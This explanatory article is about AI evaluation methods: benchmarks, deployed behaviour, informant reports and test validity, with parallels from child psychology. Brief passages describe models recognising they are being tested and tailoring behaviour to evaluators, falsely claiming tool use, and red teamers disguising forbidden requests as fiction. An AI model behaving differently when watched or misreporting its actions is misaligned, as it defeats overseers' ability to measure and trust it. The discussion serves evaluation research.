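# Structured AI evaluations, everyday behaviour and informant reports

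## Test suites, everyday use and informant reports

Companies that build language models, and the institutes and researchers who check on them, judge the models mostly by structured tests. An *evaluation suite* is a set of such tests with fixed tasks, controlled conditions and a rule for scoring the answers. A *benchmark* is an evaluation suite published so that others can run it on other models and compare the scores. Those scores guide purchases and policy, as Wang, Baumann and colleagues note in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026), and readers tend to take them to predict how the product will behave.

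*Deployed behaviour* is what an AI system does when people use it for their own purposes through the actual product. Most people encounter these systems this way, in a chat window, under conditions quite unlike a test. One way to learn about deployed behaviour is to ask those people. An *informant report* is an account or rating of a system's behaviour by someone other than the system who has dealt with it or been affected by it. For example, a student might report that a chatbot kept answering a different question from the one she had typed. Doctors and psychologists have long used informants to learn about people. The practice is new for AI, and researchers have not settled how much weight such reports deserve.

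### One test item from prompt to score

HellaSwag is a benchmark of common sense about physical situations. Each item gives the start of a description and several possible continuations, one of which is correct. UK AISI's *Tutorial* for Inspect, the evaluation software of the British government's AI Security Institute, uses an item about pet groomers demonstrating their work. In the first continuation, the person puts an object on the pet's tongue. In the third, the person shows how to trim the dog's hair with electric shears. The second and fourth are close to gibberish. An older Inspect page from UK AISI gives the third, option C, as the answer.

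Inspect splits an evaluation into a dataset, a solver and a scorer. The dataset holds the text, the four endings and the key. HellaSwag stores the key as a number counted from zero, and a short function converts it to a letter. The solver formats the question with its lettered options and sends it to the model. The scorer compares the letter in the reply with the key and marks the item right or wrong. The model's accuracy, the number shown on leaderboards, is the share of items it gets right. Inspect can also shuffle the endings, with a fixed seed so that a second laboratory gets the same order.

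Extracting the chosen letter takes some care, because models don't always reply with a bare "C". Wang and colleagues, whose Stanford audit included HellaSwag, searched each reply for set text patterns and used a small language model as a backup. Scoring open questions takes more judgement. Another item in the tutorial is about security settings for web cookies, and its reference answer names three settings, which a correct reply could phrase in many ways. A *grader*, which is a model or person who labels outputs by a fixed instruction, therefore judges whether the reply matches the reference. Unless the tester names a different grader, Inspect has the model under test grade its own answers.

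Structured tests can involve long tasks as well as short quizzes. In a "capture the flag" test, the model works in a sealed-off Linux machine and runs commands over many steps to find a hidden string of text. The scorer only checks whether that string appears in the final answer. This is still a structured test because its designers fixed the task, the conditions and the scoring rule in advance.

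### The same model in an ordinary conversation

Suppose now that a man with a nervous spaniel opens a chat app built on the same model. He writes that the dog bites when the clippers come near and that there is a wedding on Saturday. The app suggests a salon. He can't afford one. The app asks about the dog's coat, finds a video on trimming with scissors, brings up a skin complaint that he mentioned weeks ago and warns him off one kind of shampoo. On Saturday the dog looks presentable, or it doesn't. The topic is the same as in the HellaSwag item, but a good deal else has changed:

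- The user chose the task. A test designer selected the grooming item before the model ever saw it, whereas the dog owner brought a problem with a deadline and a budget in it.
- The exchange ran over several *turns*, a turn being one message from either side. His reply about the money changed what came next, so the course of the conversation was partly his doing.
- The company had placed a *system prompt* in front of the conversation, a block of standing instructions that the user doesn't see. It might tell the model to keep its answers short. Outsiders know these texts mainly from copies in circulation, which may be incomplete or out of date.
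- *Memory* carried information over from an earlier chat, as with the skin complaint. Platforms may also adapt their answers to signals from the browser session, even for a user who has switched the visible memory features off.
- The model had *tools*, which are programs it can call while it prepares an answer, such as the web search that found the video.
- The user decided whether it had gone well, by a standard of his own. Sound advice that assumes he owns a grooming table has failed him.

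Researchers usually access a model through its *API* (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another, rather than through the chat app. A plain API request doesn't include the app's hidden system prompt or any memory of the user. Researchers also usually can't be sure they are testing the same version of the model, because companies generally don't disclose exactly which version the app uses.

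Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, put the difference into a formula:

B = f(M, S, C)

B is deployed behaviour, M is the model, S is the *scaffolding* around it (system prompt, memory, tools, interface) and C is the context (who uses it, for what and under whose supervision). They imagine two clinics that use the same model. The first passes a question about a drug interaction straight to the model and returns the first reply. The second has the model collect the patient's history, medicines and allergies before it recommends anything. The two systems behave differently, but a test of M alone can't detect the difference.

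That argument is sound, but it shows only that deployed behaviour can differ between products with the same model inside. How much it does differ in the products people use has to be measured. Testers can also test more than M alone. Wang and colleagues sent fixed test items through the finished chat products, and other test designers include tools and several turns. The first and last differences on the list are harder to remove, because the designer, rather than the user, sets the task and the standard of success.

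AI researchers describe these gaps in terms from psychology. *Construct validity* is how far a test measures what it claims to measure. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) gives the example of a model that recognises a benchmark and looks up the answer key, so that its score partly reflects skill at web research. *Ecological validity* is how far test results hold for behaviour in everyday settings. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language-model benchmarks, includes in its checklist the question "would a person really use a model in this way?", and for the pet-grooming item the answer is surely no. An odd task can still predict everyday behaviour well, as reading an eye chart can predict how well someone sees the road. *Context validity* is the part of ecological validity that concerns whether a result from one setting holds in another. A tester can check it by sending the same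 question, word for word, first to the API and then to the chat app.

### What a system can do and what it tends to do

Disputes about whether tests predict everyday behaviour often confuse *capability* with *tendency*. On a philosophical account cited in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025), a system has a capability when it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". Tendency, called propensity in the technical literature, is what the system ordinarily does and how often. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system that assigns staff to tasks. It may be able to find the most productive assignment and still hand out work unfairly because of an age or gender bias. A test that leaves age and gender out of the problem would show only the ability.

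The two also behave differently as quantities. In the standard model of test-taking, the chance that a system with ability θ succeeds on an item of difficulty b is

P = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

and a sets how sharply the chance rises around b. At θ = b the chance is one half, and more ability always helps. With a tendency, too much can hurt as well as too little, so Romero-Alvarado and colleagues give each item a lower limit b₁ and an upper limit b₂ and multiply two curves:

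P = A · σ(a(θ − b₁)) · σ(a(b₂ − θ))

Here θ is the strength of the tendency and A scales the peak up to 1. Their example is a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. On average these are worth $10, $15 and $5. A very cautious system takes the first option and a reckless one takes the third. Both choose badly, though either might be able to calculate these averages easily.

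In their experiments, ability and tendency together predicted performance better than either alone. This is an example of *incremental validity*, the improvement in prediction from adding a second source of evidence to the first. Informant reports could therefore be worth collecting even if they are mediocre predictors, as long as they contain information that tests miss. Even accurate reports could add nothing if the tests already capture the same information.

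The practical question about a tendency is usually its *prevalence*, meaning how often the behaviour occurs as a share of all conversations or turns in use. If a model falsely claimed to have used a tool in 10 of every 100,000 messages, each billion prompts would bring 100,000 such replies, and ChatGPT's users send billions of prompts a day. An ordinary stress test can't measure prevalence, because its designers pick prompts that are difficult or provocative, and the failure rate on those is a poor guide to the rate across normal traffic. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method intended to estimate prevalence. In a *deployment simulation*, the company takes recent real conversations, removes the old model's reply, has the unreleased model write a new one and examines the results before release.

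Repeated success in tests is decent evidence that a system can do something, but good conduct in tests is weaker evidence that it will behave well elsewhere. One reason is *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition, stated or detectable, that it is being tested. A model may write in its *chain of thought*, the working text it produces before an answer, that the prompt looks like an evaluation, and then consider what the evaluator would like. *AI Behavioral Science* (2026), a research agenda by social and computer scientists, compares this to demand effects in human experiments, where participants adjust their behaviour to what they think the experimenter wants.

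### Informants about people and about AI systems

A doctor who suspects dementia can give the patient a memory test and question someone who lives with the patient. *Informant accuracy of IQCODE, AD8 and GPCOGi for diagnosis of dementia* (Chingono, Creavin and colleagues, 2025) defines an informant as a person close to the patient, such as a relative, friend or caregiver, who can provide information to aid the diagnosis. NICE, which issues clinical guidance in England, advocates using a structured informant questionnaire in the initial assessment. The short version of the IQCODE, a widely used questionnaire, has 16 questions. The informant compares the patient now with the patient ten years ago, rating each item from 1 ("much improved") to 5 ("much worse"), and the doctor averages the ratings.

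A single test measures how well the patient does that day, and a retired professor may pass it after a steep decline. His wife can compare him with how he was in earlier years. The informant must have known the patient for at least ten years, which *Informant questionnaire on cognitive decline in the elderly (IQCODE)* calls a key requirement. Doctors can also ask the patient, but *Characterizing healthy samples for studies of human cognitive aging* observes that memory complaints are so common in old age that they don't necessarily point to anything abnormal. Child psychologists use informants too. They often ask both a parent and a teacher about the same child, because one sees the child at home and the other in class, and the two may disagree without either being wrong.

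Users are the closest AI equivalent to the spouse as an informant. They know what they wanted and whether they got it, which a transcript may not show. The thumbs-up button in a chat app records whether a reply pleased them at that moment, but not what they were trying to do. *MonitrLLM* (Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues, 2026) therefore presents a browser extension that lets users submit a conversation with its purpose and their own verdict.

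Expert testers are another group. They include *red teamers*, who try to provoke failures, for instance by disguising a forbidden request as fiction. They know where systems tend to break, but their findings depend on what they thought to try. Affected outsiders, such as a job applicant whom a screening system rejected or the owner of a website that an automated agent flooded with requests, may never have typed a prompt. Other models can also act as informants, as when one AI agent describes how another behaved on a task they shared. A model that only labels transcripts by a fixed instruction is a grader in the sense above, although the distinction is blurred in practice. A system's own answers to questions about its traits or conduct are *self-report*, as when a chatbot rates its own honesty at nine out of ten.

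The comparison with medicine is imperfect in places. The wife has known one man for decades, whereas the chatbot's user deals with a product that the company can update or withdraw without notice, and that may give two different answers to the same question. The user's phrasing also shapes the answers, so a report about the system is partly about the person who wrote the prompts. However, ChatGPT alone has more than 900 million weekly users, which gives it far more potential informants than any patient has.

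### The case for tests and the case for reports

Tests let researchers control conditions. They can give two models identical items, and a second laboratory can repeat the run to check the result. By contrast, a user who complains that the new version is worse than the old one may have given it a harder problem. Researchers can also use tests to look for dangers too rare to turn up by chance. OpenAI keeps its targeted tests alongside deployment simulation because a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a sample of a million.

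Informant reports come from everyday use, which is the setting people care about, and they include what the user was trying to do. Researchers outside the companies can also obtain them. Records of real conversations would often be better evidence, but they are private, and OpenAI acknowledges that outside evaluators generally cannot see them.

Reports can mislead because they depend on who sends them and why. Ojewale and colleagues asked their participants for conversations that seemed worth reflecting on. That was reasonable, but it means the share of bad conversations can't be read as a prevalence. The reporter's state of mind can also affect a report. Chingono and colleagues cite a study in which wives with more anxiety or depressive symptoms tended to rate their husbands as more impaired. Chingono and colleagues' own data support using informant questionnaires to rule dementia out, but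 not to rule it in.

*Why AI evals need to reflect the real world*, by Chowdhury and Kumar, makes the most forceful complaint against benchmarks. Its example is Devin, an early coding agent that did impressively on the programming benchmark SWE-bench but performed unevenly when people tried it on their own work. Chowdhury and Kumar run organisations that carry out real-world evaluations, so they have a stake in the argument, and one old product doesn't establish a pattern. But the hands-on trials that exposed Devin's weaknesses were informant reports from expert testers, so anyone who cites them against the benchmark has already accepted that such reports can be evidence.

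## What a test score can support: validity in theory and in published benchmarks

Devin's score on SWE-bench measured how many programming problems from a fixed set it had solved. Anyone who expected it to do equally well on their own code was assuming, for instance, that the problems resembled theirs and that the scoring rewarded the right things. Educational and psychological testers have argued for seventy years about how to check such assumptions. Their work helps to identify which assumption was wrong when a product scores well but disappoints its users.

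### From the score to the claim

In 1955, Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl published the founding paper on construct validity, in which they asked how to validate a test of something unobservable. Psychologists call an unobservable property, such as openness to experience, a *construct*. It can't be measured directly, as height can with a tape measure, so they judge a test of it partly by how its scores relate to other scores.

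*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) uses mathematics benchmarks as an example. If two benchmarks both measure mathematical ability, models that do well on one should tend to do well on the other (*convergent validity*). Scores on the two should also correlate more strongly with each other than with scores on a history quiz (*discriminant validity*). If all benchmarks correlate equally well with one another, the scores are evidence that some models are better at benchmarks in general, but not that there is a separate ability in mathematics. Some safety benchmarks may have this problem. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a European Commission review of about 110 critical papers, cites evidence that safety scores correlate strongly with general capability. A developer could therefore report a gain in safety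 when its model had only become more capable.

Samuel Messick, who titled a 1998 paper "Test Validity: A Matter of Consequence", extended the question of validity to what people do with a score. AI benchmark results can now have legal consequences. Under the EU's AI Act, they can help determine whether a general-purpose model counts as a systemic risk. The same result might be good enough to help a hobbyist choose a model but far too weak to support that legal decision.

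Michael Kane turned these ideas into a procedure. The Center for Assessment's *Exploring Validity Theory in Practice* credits it to his 2006 chapter, with roots in Cronbach's work of the 1970s. The tester writes out each claim needed to get from the answers to the conclusion, then looks for evidence for each one. On this view, testers validate a particular interpretation of the scores rather than the test itself, and a more ambitious interpretation needs more support. *A contemporary approach to validity arguments*, a practical guide to Kane's framework, lists four inferences: scoring, generalisation, extrapolation and implications.

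Suppose a model gets 90% on a set of medical exam questions, so a clinic decides to let patients ask it about their symptoms. Scoring is the step from the model's replies to marks. Generalisation is the inference that the model would also get about 90% on all the questions the examiners might have set. Extrapolation is the step from answering exam questions to answering a worried father who describes a rash at midnight. The implication is the decision to let patients use the model, which also depends on things no score measures, such as whom the father would otherwise have asked.

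Scoring fails when the answer key is wrong, but it can also fail when every mark is correct, because a right-or-wrong mark ignores the size of an error. Perrett, Elliott and colleagues (2026), in *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative*, gave ChatGPT Codex 5.2, an OpenAI coding model, the instructions from a 2016 competition for statisticians. The task was to write a single script that would estimate the effect of a treatment in each of 7,700 datasets, which neither the model nor the human contestants could see. They asked for the script twenty times. Three of the scripts didn't run, so the model would have scored 85% on a test that checked only whether the code ran. Eight were about as accurate as the middling human entries. Five were badly wrong, and in two of those the typical error exceeded 100 billion standard deviations of the outcome, where an effect of 0.8 counts as large.

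Those twenty runs also show why it is risky to generalise from one, since a tester who had asked only once could have received a respectable script or an absurd one. The study covers one task and a model that newer ones have overtaken, so its failure rates shouldn't be applied to current systems. Its criticism of method is harder to dismiss, because a benchmark that asks each question once and counts correct answers can't reveal either problem in any model.

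Generalisation also depends on how the designers chose their questions. *Measuring what Matters* gives the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that students take without calculators. The examiners pick numbers that are easy to handle on paper, so a high score is poor evidence about arithmetic with large numbers, which language models struggle with. Another danger is *contamination*, since a model's training data may include the questions or close variants of them. When researchers tested models on new questions similar to those in GSM8K, a benchmark of school arithmetic problems, performance dropped significantly. *Validation of educational assessments* lists evidence that would support generalising from a score, including a sampling plan, an adequate number of items and agreement between raters.

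Extrapolating from test scores requires comparing them with what happens outside the test. Adding more items of the same kind can't replace that comparison.

### Content, task and setting

One substitute for that comparison is to make the test resemble the situation of interest. In 2001 Mark Schmuckler proposed judging this resemblance on three dimensions instead of treating ecological validity as a single quality. The three dimensions are the content participants encounter, the task or response researchers ask for, and the context in which the study takes place. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science uses the example of aggression in children. A researcher could watch children in the school yard (context), study the exchanges that lead up to a fight (content) and record actual blows (response).

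The dimensions apply readily to language models, and a test can be realistic on one dimension but not on another. For example, a tester might take a message that a real patient wrote, ask the model to pick one of four diagnoses, and send the request through an API with no system prompt. The content is realistic, but the setting isn't, and neither is the task, because patients don't supply four options.

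Holleman, Hooge and colleagues (2020), in *The 'Real-World Approach' and Its Problems*, think that the concept of ecological validity has become too vague to guide anyone. They argue that researchers seldom define it and often use it to dismiss experiments they dislike. Breaking it into dimensions doesn't solve this, because people still have to rate each dimension as natural or artificial, simple or complex, and those ratings depend on the rater. Their best example is a dispute from the end of the nineteenth century. Edward Thorndike shut hungry cats in boxes that opened when the cat pushed a latch, and timed their escapes. His critic Mills objected that a cat in a small box can't be expected to behave naturally. Thorndike replied that Mills had called the situations unnatural without showing what made them unsuitable.

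Egon Brunswik, who introduced the term "ecological validity" to psychology, used it specifically for the correlation between a cue that reaches the senses and an object in the world, such as between the size of an image on the retina and the size of the thing seen. He used a different term, *representative design*, for sampling an experiment's situations from the conditions to which the results should apply. Later writers merged the two. Holleman and colleagues want researchers to name the context they mean instead of appealing to the "real world". For example, someone who studies where people look while they bake a cake together should describe the results as being about cake-baking.

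The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science is less critical of the term. It accepts that researchers use ecological validity as a "checkbox" for their own work and a "cudgel" against other people's, but argues that a term can change its meaning without harm, and says the analysis by dimensions helps clarify what particular studies can show. Kvavilashvili and Ellis distinguish representativeness (the test resembles everyday life) from generalisability (the results hold there). Reading an eye chart is unlike most everyday tasks, but the results generalise fairly well. Clinical neuropsychologists mostly use ecological validity to mean generalisability, which they can measure by checking how well a test predicts a patient's difficulties with cooking or shopping.

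Holleman and colleagues seem right that the phrase "ecological validity" is too vague on its own. A benchmark designer can act on the complaint that none of her prompts came from a patient, but not on the complaint that her test "lacks ecological validity". Their criticism doesn't undermine representative design, which in practice means deciding which users and which product a claim about an AI covers, then sampling prompts from there. A company with millions of logged conversations can do this more literally than Brunswik could, but an academic designer usually has to write or borrow the prompts.

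### What 445 benchmark papers did

*Measuring what Matters* gives the broadest picture of current practice. Its reviewers began with 46,114 papers published from 2018 to 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. They kept the 2,189 whose title or abstract mentioned both benchmarks and language models. They then used GPT-4o mini, a small language model, to discard papers that didn't introduce a benchmark or that needed audio or video, which left 522. In a check on 50 papers, the model wrongly discarded one of the nine that belonged. Twenty-nine experts read the 522 and kept 445.

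The experts answered the same questions, grouped under four headings, about each paper. The *phenomenon* is what the benchmark is supposed to measure, the *task* is what the model has to do, the *metric* is how the designers score it, and the *claim* is what they conclude. For GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right number.

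Most papers (78.2%) defined their phenomenon, but about half of the definitions were of disputed terms, such as "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and another 28.5% used only constructed tasks, such as questions about what the characters in an invented conversation believe. Many benchmarks relied on readily available datasets, either entirely (12.3%) or in part (27.0%). Only 17.1% drew any of their items at random from a defined set. All of this weakens the generalisation step, which comes before any inference about everyday use.

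Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and leaderboards usually show scores without a margin of error. On a benchmark of 200 questions, a score of 72% has a margin of error of about six points either way, so a two-point lead over another model may be due to chance.

Extrapolation can be tested by comparing benchmark results with a more realistic setting, for example by comparing a model's score on medical questions with its performance in helping doctors. The main text reports that 31.2% of the papers made such a comparison, but the appendix shows that this figure includes 119 cases in which the reviewers had judged the benchmark to be realistic already. Only 23 papers, about 5%, had made a comparison. Nearly all the designers left readers to judge whether the scores would hold in actual use.

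The reviewers' own reliability limits how much weight these percentages can bear. Two experts independently read a random sample of 46 papers, and the review reports how often they agreed, with a correction for chance:

κ = (P − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

P is the share of papers on which the two experts gave the same answer, and k is the number of possible answers. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than guessing would produce. κ averaged 0.524 across all questions, which is moderate agreement. On whether a paper defined its phenomenon, a yes-or-no question, the experts agreed 53.7% of the time, so κ was only 0.07. They agreed on the realism of the task for 31.7% of papers and on the sampling method for 37.8%.

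The figure of 78.2% for definitions is therefore close to worthless as a precise estimate. The figures on realism are also uncertain and hard to reconcile, since the reviewers counted 119 benchmarks as realistic under one question but found complete real-world tasks in fewer than 10% under another. This supports Holleman and colleagues, because experts with a written codebook still couldn't agree on what a realistic task was. The 5% figure is more dependable. Although the experts agreed only 58.5% of the time on the question behind it, a great many papers would have to change category before direct comparison with use looked common.

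The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, so it may miss tests that matter a good deal in practice. Its coverage ends before the newer benchmarks for long tasks with tools appeared.

From their findings the reviewers drew up a checklist with eight headings:

1. Define the phenomenon.
2. Measure that phenomenon and nothing else.
3. Build a representative set of items.
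4. Acknowledge the limits of reused data.
5. Prepare for contamination.
6. Compare models with statistical methods.
7. Analyse the errors.
8. Justify the benchmark's construct validity.

The reviewers apply it to GSM8K, which does fairly well. Its designers wrote the problems from scratch, explained what they meant by reasoning and reported results over several runs, but they published no error analysis and kept no secret items to detect contamination. The reviewers conclude that GSM8K is generally valid as a measure of school arithmetic but less clearly valid as a measure of "logical reasoning" in general. This illustrates Kane's point about ambitious interpretations.

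Most of the checklist concerns scoring and generalisation. The eighth heading covers the benchmark's relevance to real applications, which designers can justify with an argument. No item calls for comparing scores with results from real use, although the reviewers had checked all 445 papers for that comparison. A designer could therefore complete the checklist without any evidence that the scores predict behaviour in deployment.

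### Estimating abilities from many scores at once

Kearns, who was also one of the reviewers, has tried to give construct validity a statistical basis. The thesis uses scores from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public site that ran the same tests on thousands of downloadable models. After dropping models with missing results, Kearns had 4,395 models, each with scores on 19 groups of multiple-choice puzzles from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark. In one group the model has to spot sarcasm, and in another it has to keep track of objects as people swap them.

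The method starts from the *factor model* that psychologists use for intelligence tests:

x = Lf + e

Here x is the list of one model's 19 scores, and f is a shorter list of its unobserved abilities. L holds the *loadings*, the weights that set how much each score depends on each ability, and e is error specific to one group of puzzles, such as that caused by confusing instructions. Software searches for the values that make the observed scores most likely. If the sarcasm and causal-judgement puzzles load heavily on one ability and the counting puzzles don't, that is evidence of convergent and discriminant validity.

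Language models pose a problem that people don't, because they vary enormously in size (the number of adjustable values set during training) and larger models do better at nearly everything. When Kearns fitted the plain factor model, a single factor accounted for 72% of the variance the puzzles shared, and larger models scored higher on it. Earlier researchers had found a similar factor and named it "Artificial General Ability", after the general factor in human intelligence. Kearns suspects that their factor mostly reflected model size.

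The alternative, which the thesis calls the structured capabilities model, changes the procedure as follows.

1. Each score B is adjusted for guessing and for the ceiling at 100%. If c is the score that guessing would give, the main part of the new value is log((B − c)/(1 − B)). With two options, c is 50%. A score of 75% lies halfway between guessing and perfection and becomes 0, while 95% becomes 2.2 and 99% becomes 3.9, so the last few points count for more.
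2. Kearns compares the data with random data of the same dimensions to decide how many abilities to look for. The answer was five.
3. Size enters as a cause of ability. Each ability equals w·log(n) + ε, where n is the model's size, w is how fast that ability grows with size, and ε is how far the model does better or worse than its size would suggest.
4. The adjusted scores then depend on the abilities through loadings, with a separate error for each group of puzzles, as before.

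This way of fitting replaced the large factor with three of more even size, which explained 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. The first loads on simple counting and reading formulas, and the second on puzzles that need a feel for language, such as recognising sarcasm. The third, which appears mainly in the largest models, loads on keeping track of several steps.

In Kearns's thesis, the adjustment for guessing and ceilings seems to have broken up the dominant factor. A version that adjusted the scores as in step 1 but left size out produced almost the same three factors, at 41%, 37% and 14%. Kearns instead concludes that including size exposed the general factor as an illusion. AIC and BIC, two standard criteria that penalise needless complexity, favoured the model with size, but the usual measures of how closely a model reproduces the data favoured the one without. An earlier study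 of the same leaderboard cut 3,862 models to 591 to remove redundant ones. Kearns kept them all, so near-copies probably count as separate observations, which may make every version look better than it is.

Kearns then tested how well the new method predicts scores. For each of the 19 groups of puzzles, Kearns estimated the models' abilities from the other 18 groups, used the weaker 80% of models to learn how scores on the hidden group depended on those abilities, and predicted the scores of the top 20%. The average squared error was 1.156, compared with 1.473 for an existing method that ignores measurement error and 3.561 for predictions from model size alone. The new method beat the existing one on 12 of the 19 groups, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.64), and about 70% of the average gap came from a single group, on sequences of events.

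The thesis makes a reasonable case that several scores, properly combined, predict a new score better than model size does, which is useful support for generalising from some puzzles to others. But it predicts only scores on other multiple-choice puzzles, and Kearns acknowledges that these bear little resemblance to real situations and don't address safety. Even with a more precise estimate of a model's abilities, the clinic wouldn't know how often the model will mislead a patient, because that also depends on what patients ask.

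### When the mix of prompts is wrong

An invented example shows how much the mix of prompts can matter. A company compares how often two models give some kind of unacceptable reply. Half the prompts in its evaluation suite are *adversarial*, meaning written to provoke such replies, and the other half are ordinary. In real use of the product, only 0.2% of prompts are adversarial.

| | Failures on adversarial prompts | Failures on ordinary prompts | Average in the suite | Average in use |
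|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10% | 0.1% | 5.05% | about 0.12% |
| Model B | 4% | 0.3% | 2.15% | about 0.31% |

Both averages come from one formula, in which q is the adversarial share of prompts:

failure rate = q × (adversarial rate) + (1 − q) × (ordinary rate)

With q at 50%, model A's failure rate is 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 0.1% = 5.05%, and B looks more than twice as safe. With q at 0.2%, A's rate is 0.002 × 10% + 0.998 × 0.1%, or about 0.12%, and B fails more than twice as often as A. The ranking reverses even though every reply was scored correctly and both models respond to each prompt in use exactly as they did in the suite. The only error is extrapolating from an average over the wrong mix of prompts. The two failure rates are equal when about 3.2% of prompts are adversarial, so the company needs only a rough estimate of its traffic to know whether its share is above or below that.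 Conversation logs or deployment simulation can supply that estimate.

The suite's second weakness is that it has too few ordinary prompts, which produce most of the failures in use. If it contains 1,000 of them, A will fail about one and B about three, a difference that could easily be chance. The company would need roughly 8,000 ordinary prompts per model to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

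The company would still be wrong to discard the suite and choose A. In a million prompts from real users, A would fail on about 200 adversarial prompts and 998 ordinary ones, and B on about 80 and 2,994. If the ordinary failures are clumsy remarks and the adversarial ones are usable instructions for making a poison, most people would prefer B. On these numbers, B does less harm overall if an adversarial failure is more than about 17 times as bad as an ordinary one. The company therefore needs both failure rates for each model and a judgement about how bad each kind of failure is, because no single failure rate, in the suite or in use, measures severity.

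Failure rates on adversarial prompts are also very hard to measure without a structured test. A random sample of 5,000 real prompts would include about ten adversarial ones, and A would fail on about one of them. The company would have to search half a million real prompts to collect 1,000 adversarial ones. Its testers can instead write 1,000 and see about 100 failures from A and 40 from B. They can also give both models the same prompts, which isn't possible with logs from two products. Eriksson and colleagues note that benchmarks are cheap enough for developers to run repeatedly while a model is still in training, when it has no users to ask.

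Eriksson and colleagues also object to testing a model once and treating the result as settled. The example gives one reason to agree: the adversarial share of 0.2% describes today's users. If people learned that model A gives way one time in ten, more of them would come to it with bad intentions, and the average rate at which it gives way in use would rise towards the suite's figure.

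## Tests and informant reports in the assessment of people

Much of what psychologists have learned from using tests and informants together comes from research on *executive function*, the mental processes people use to direct their thoughts and behaviour towards a goal. In *Assessment of executive functions in school-aged children*, Souissi, Chamari and Bellaj (2022) found that researchers disagree about the number of processes, but that most accept three: inhibition (holding back an impulse), working memory (keeping information in mind while using it) and cognitive flexibility (switching between rules).

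### What the tasks and the ratings ask

Pastorino, Aquino and colleagues (2026), in *Preschool executive functions and longitudinal school functioning*, used both tests and informant reports with 211 preschool children in southern Italy. Each child spent about twenty minutes with a neuropsychologist in a quiet room at the kindergarten. In the Night and Day task, which tests inhibition, the child sees a picture of a moon and has to say "day". In Spin the Pots, which tests working memory, the child searches a set of pots that the tester covers and rotates between searches, and has to remember which pots they have already searched. In Card Sort, which tests flexibility, the child sorts cards by shape and then has to switch to colour.

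Parents and teachers separately filled in the BRIEF-P, a questionnaire about everyday behaviour, rating each of its 63 items "never", "sometimes" or "often". Sixteen of the items concern impulse control, and seventeen concern keeping information in mind during activities with several steps. A rating is somebody's judgement of how often the child has trouble at home or in class, whereas a task records whether the child managed something once, when an adult asked for it.

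The two methods agreed only weakly. Children who did better on Night and Day had slightly fewer problems with inhibition according to their teachers (a correlation of 0.18, where 1 would mean that both methods ranked the children identically). For Spin the Pots and teachers' ratings of working memory, the correlation was 0.17. With parents' ratings, the correlations were 0.11 and 0.06, neither clearly different from zero. Card Sort scores did not match either group's ratings, but 64% of the children scored in the top quarter for their age, so the test was too easy to show differences between them.

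Tests and ratings of executive function usually correlate weakly. *Do performance‐based measures and ratings of executive function assess the same construct?* (Toplak, West and Stanovich, 2013) collected 286 correlations between the two from 20 studies of children and adults. Only 68 were statistically significant, and the median was 0.19, so either measure accounts for under 4% of the variation in the other. Self-ratings correlate no better with tests. *Self-report versus performance based executive functioning in people with psychotic disorders* (van Aken, Rietveld and colleagues, 2023) found a correlation of practically zero (−0.05) between a planning task and patients' ratings of their own executive function.

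Tests and reports agree better about some other abilities. Pastorino and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 48 studies of children aged two to five, in which direct assessments and adults' reports correlated at 0.45 on average. They agreed more about mathematics and literacy than about executive function. A likely reason is that a parent can hear whether a child can count to twenty, but has to infer poor inhibition from many separate incidents.

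### What each method adds to a prediction

Two measures that barely agree could both be useful, or one could be useless. To find out, Pastorino and colleagues obtained the children's primary-school reports about four years later and had complete data for 191 children. The reports gave each child one of four levels in each of six subjects. The researchers first predicted these levels from age, sex and family background, then added the three task scores, the parent's overall rating and the teacher's overall rating, in that order, checking at each step whether the prediction improved.

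The tasks improved predictions of school results in writing and in both branches of mathematics (numbers, and space and geometry). Parents' ratings then improved predictions for every subject except writing, and teachers' ratings improved them for all six. In reading, a teacher's rating that was worse by one standard deviation multiplied the odds of a lower level by 1.9, which would raise a child's chance of being in the bottom two levels from 35% to about 51%. Once the teachers' ratings were in the model, the parents' ratings helped only with numbers, but Spin the Pots still helped with both branches of mathematics. Most of the variation in school results remained unexplained. The full models reached only 0.18 to 0.23 on a common index of fit that runs from 0 to 1.

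The evidence that teachers are the best informants is weak. When the researchers compared the weights of the two ratings directly, the teacher's was significantly larger only for writing. The outcome also favoured teachers, because it consisted of other teachers' marks for work in other classrooms. Children's results on a standardised test might have been harder to predict from ratings. In *The Correspondence Between Executive Functioning and Academic Achievement Among Children*, a 2025 study of children exposed to alcohol before birth, caregivers' ratings of working memory correlated at −0.02 with a test of word reading and −0.09 with one of mathematical problem solving. That study had different informants and a different group of only about 65 children, so the comparison is suggestive at best. Pastorino and colleagues also had no early measure of intelligence or language, either of which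 could affect both the ratings and the later marks.

Still, experts may underrate informants. *Simple questionnaires outperform behavioral tasks to measure socio-emotional skills in students* reports that, in low-income French schools, questionnaires predicted outcomes better than a behavioural task did. Teachers' questionnaires correlated most strongly with behaviour and school results, although researchers had considered them the worst method.

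### Three explanations for weak agreement

Toplak and colleagues conclude that tasks measure how efficiently someone's mind works, while ratings measure a different construct, how well that person pursues goals in daily life. This is close to the distinction between capability and tendency, since a boy may be able to wait his turn when a psychologist asks him to but seldom do it at home. *Autism Traits Predict Self-reported Executive Functioning Deficits in Everyday Life* summarises the view of McAuley and colleagues, who suggest that there is one construct, with tasks measuring the skill and ratings measuring its use. They also point out that testers minimise distractions and give the person a good deal of structure, help that everyday life doesn't offer.

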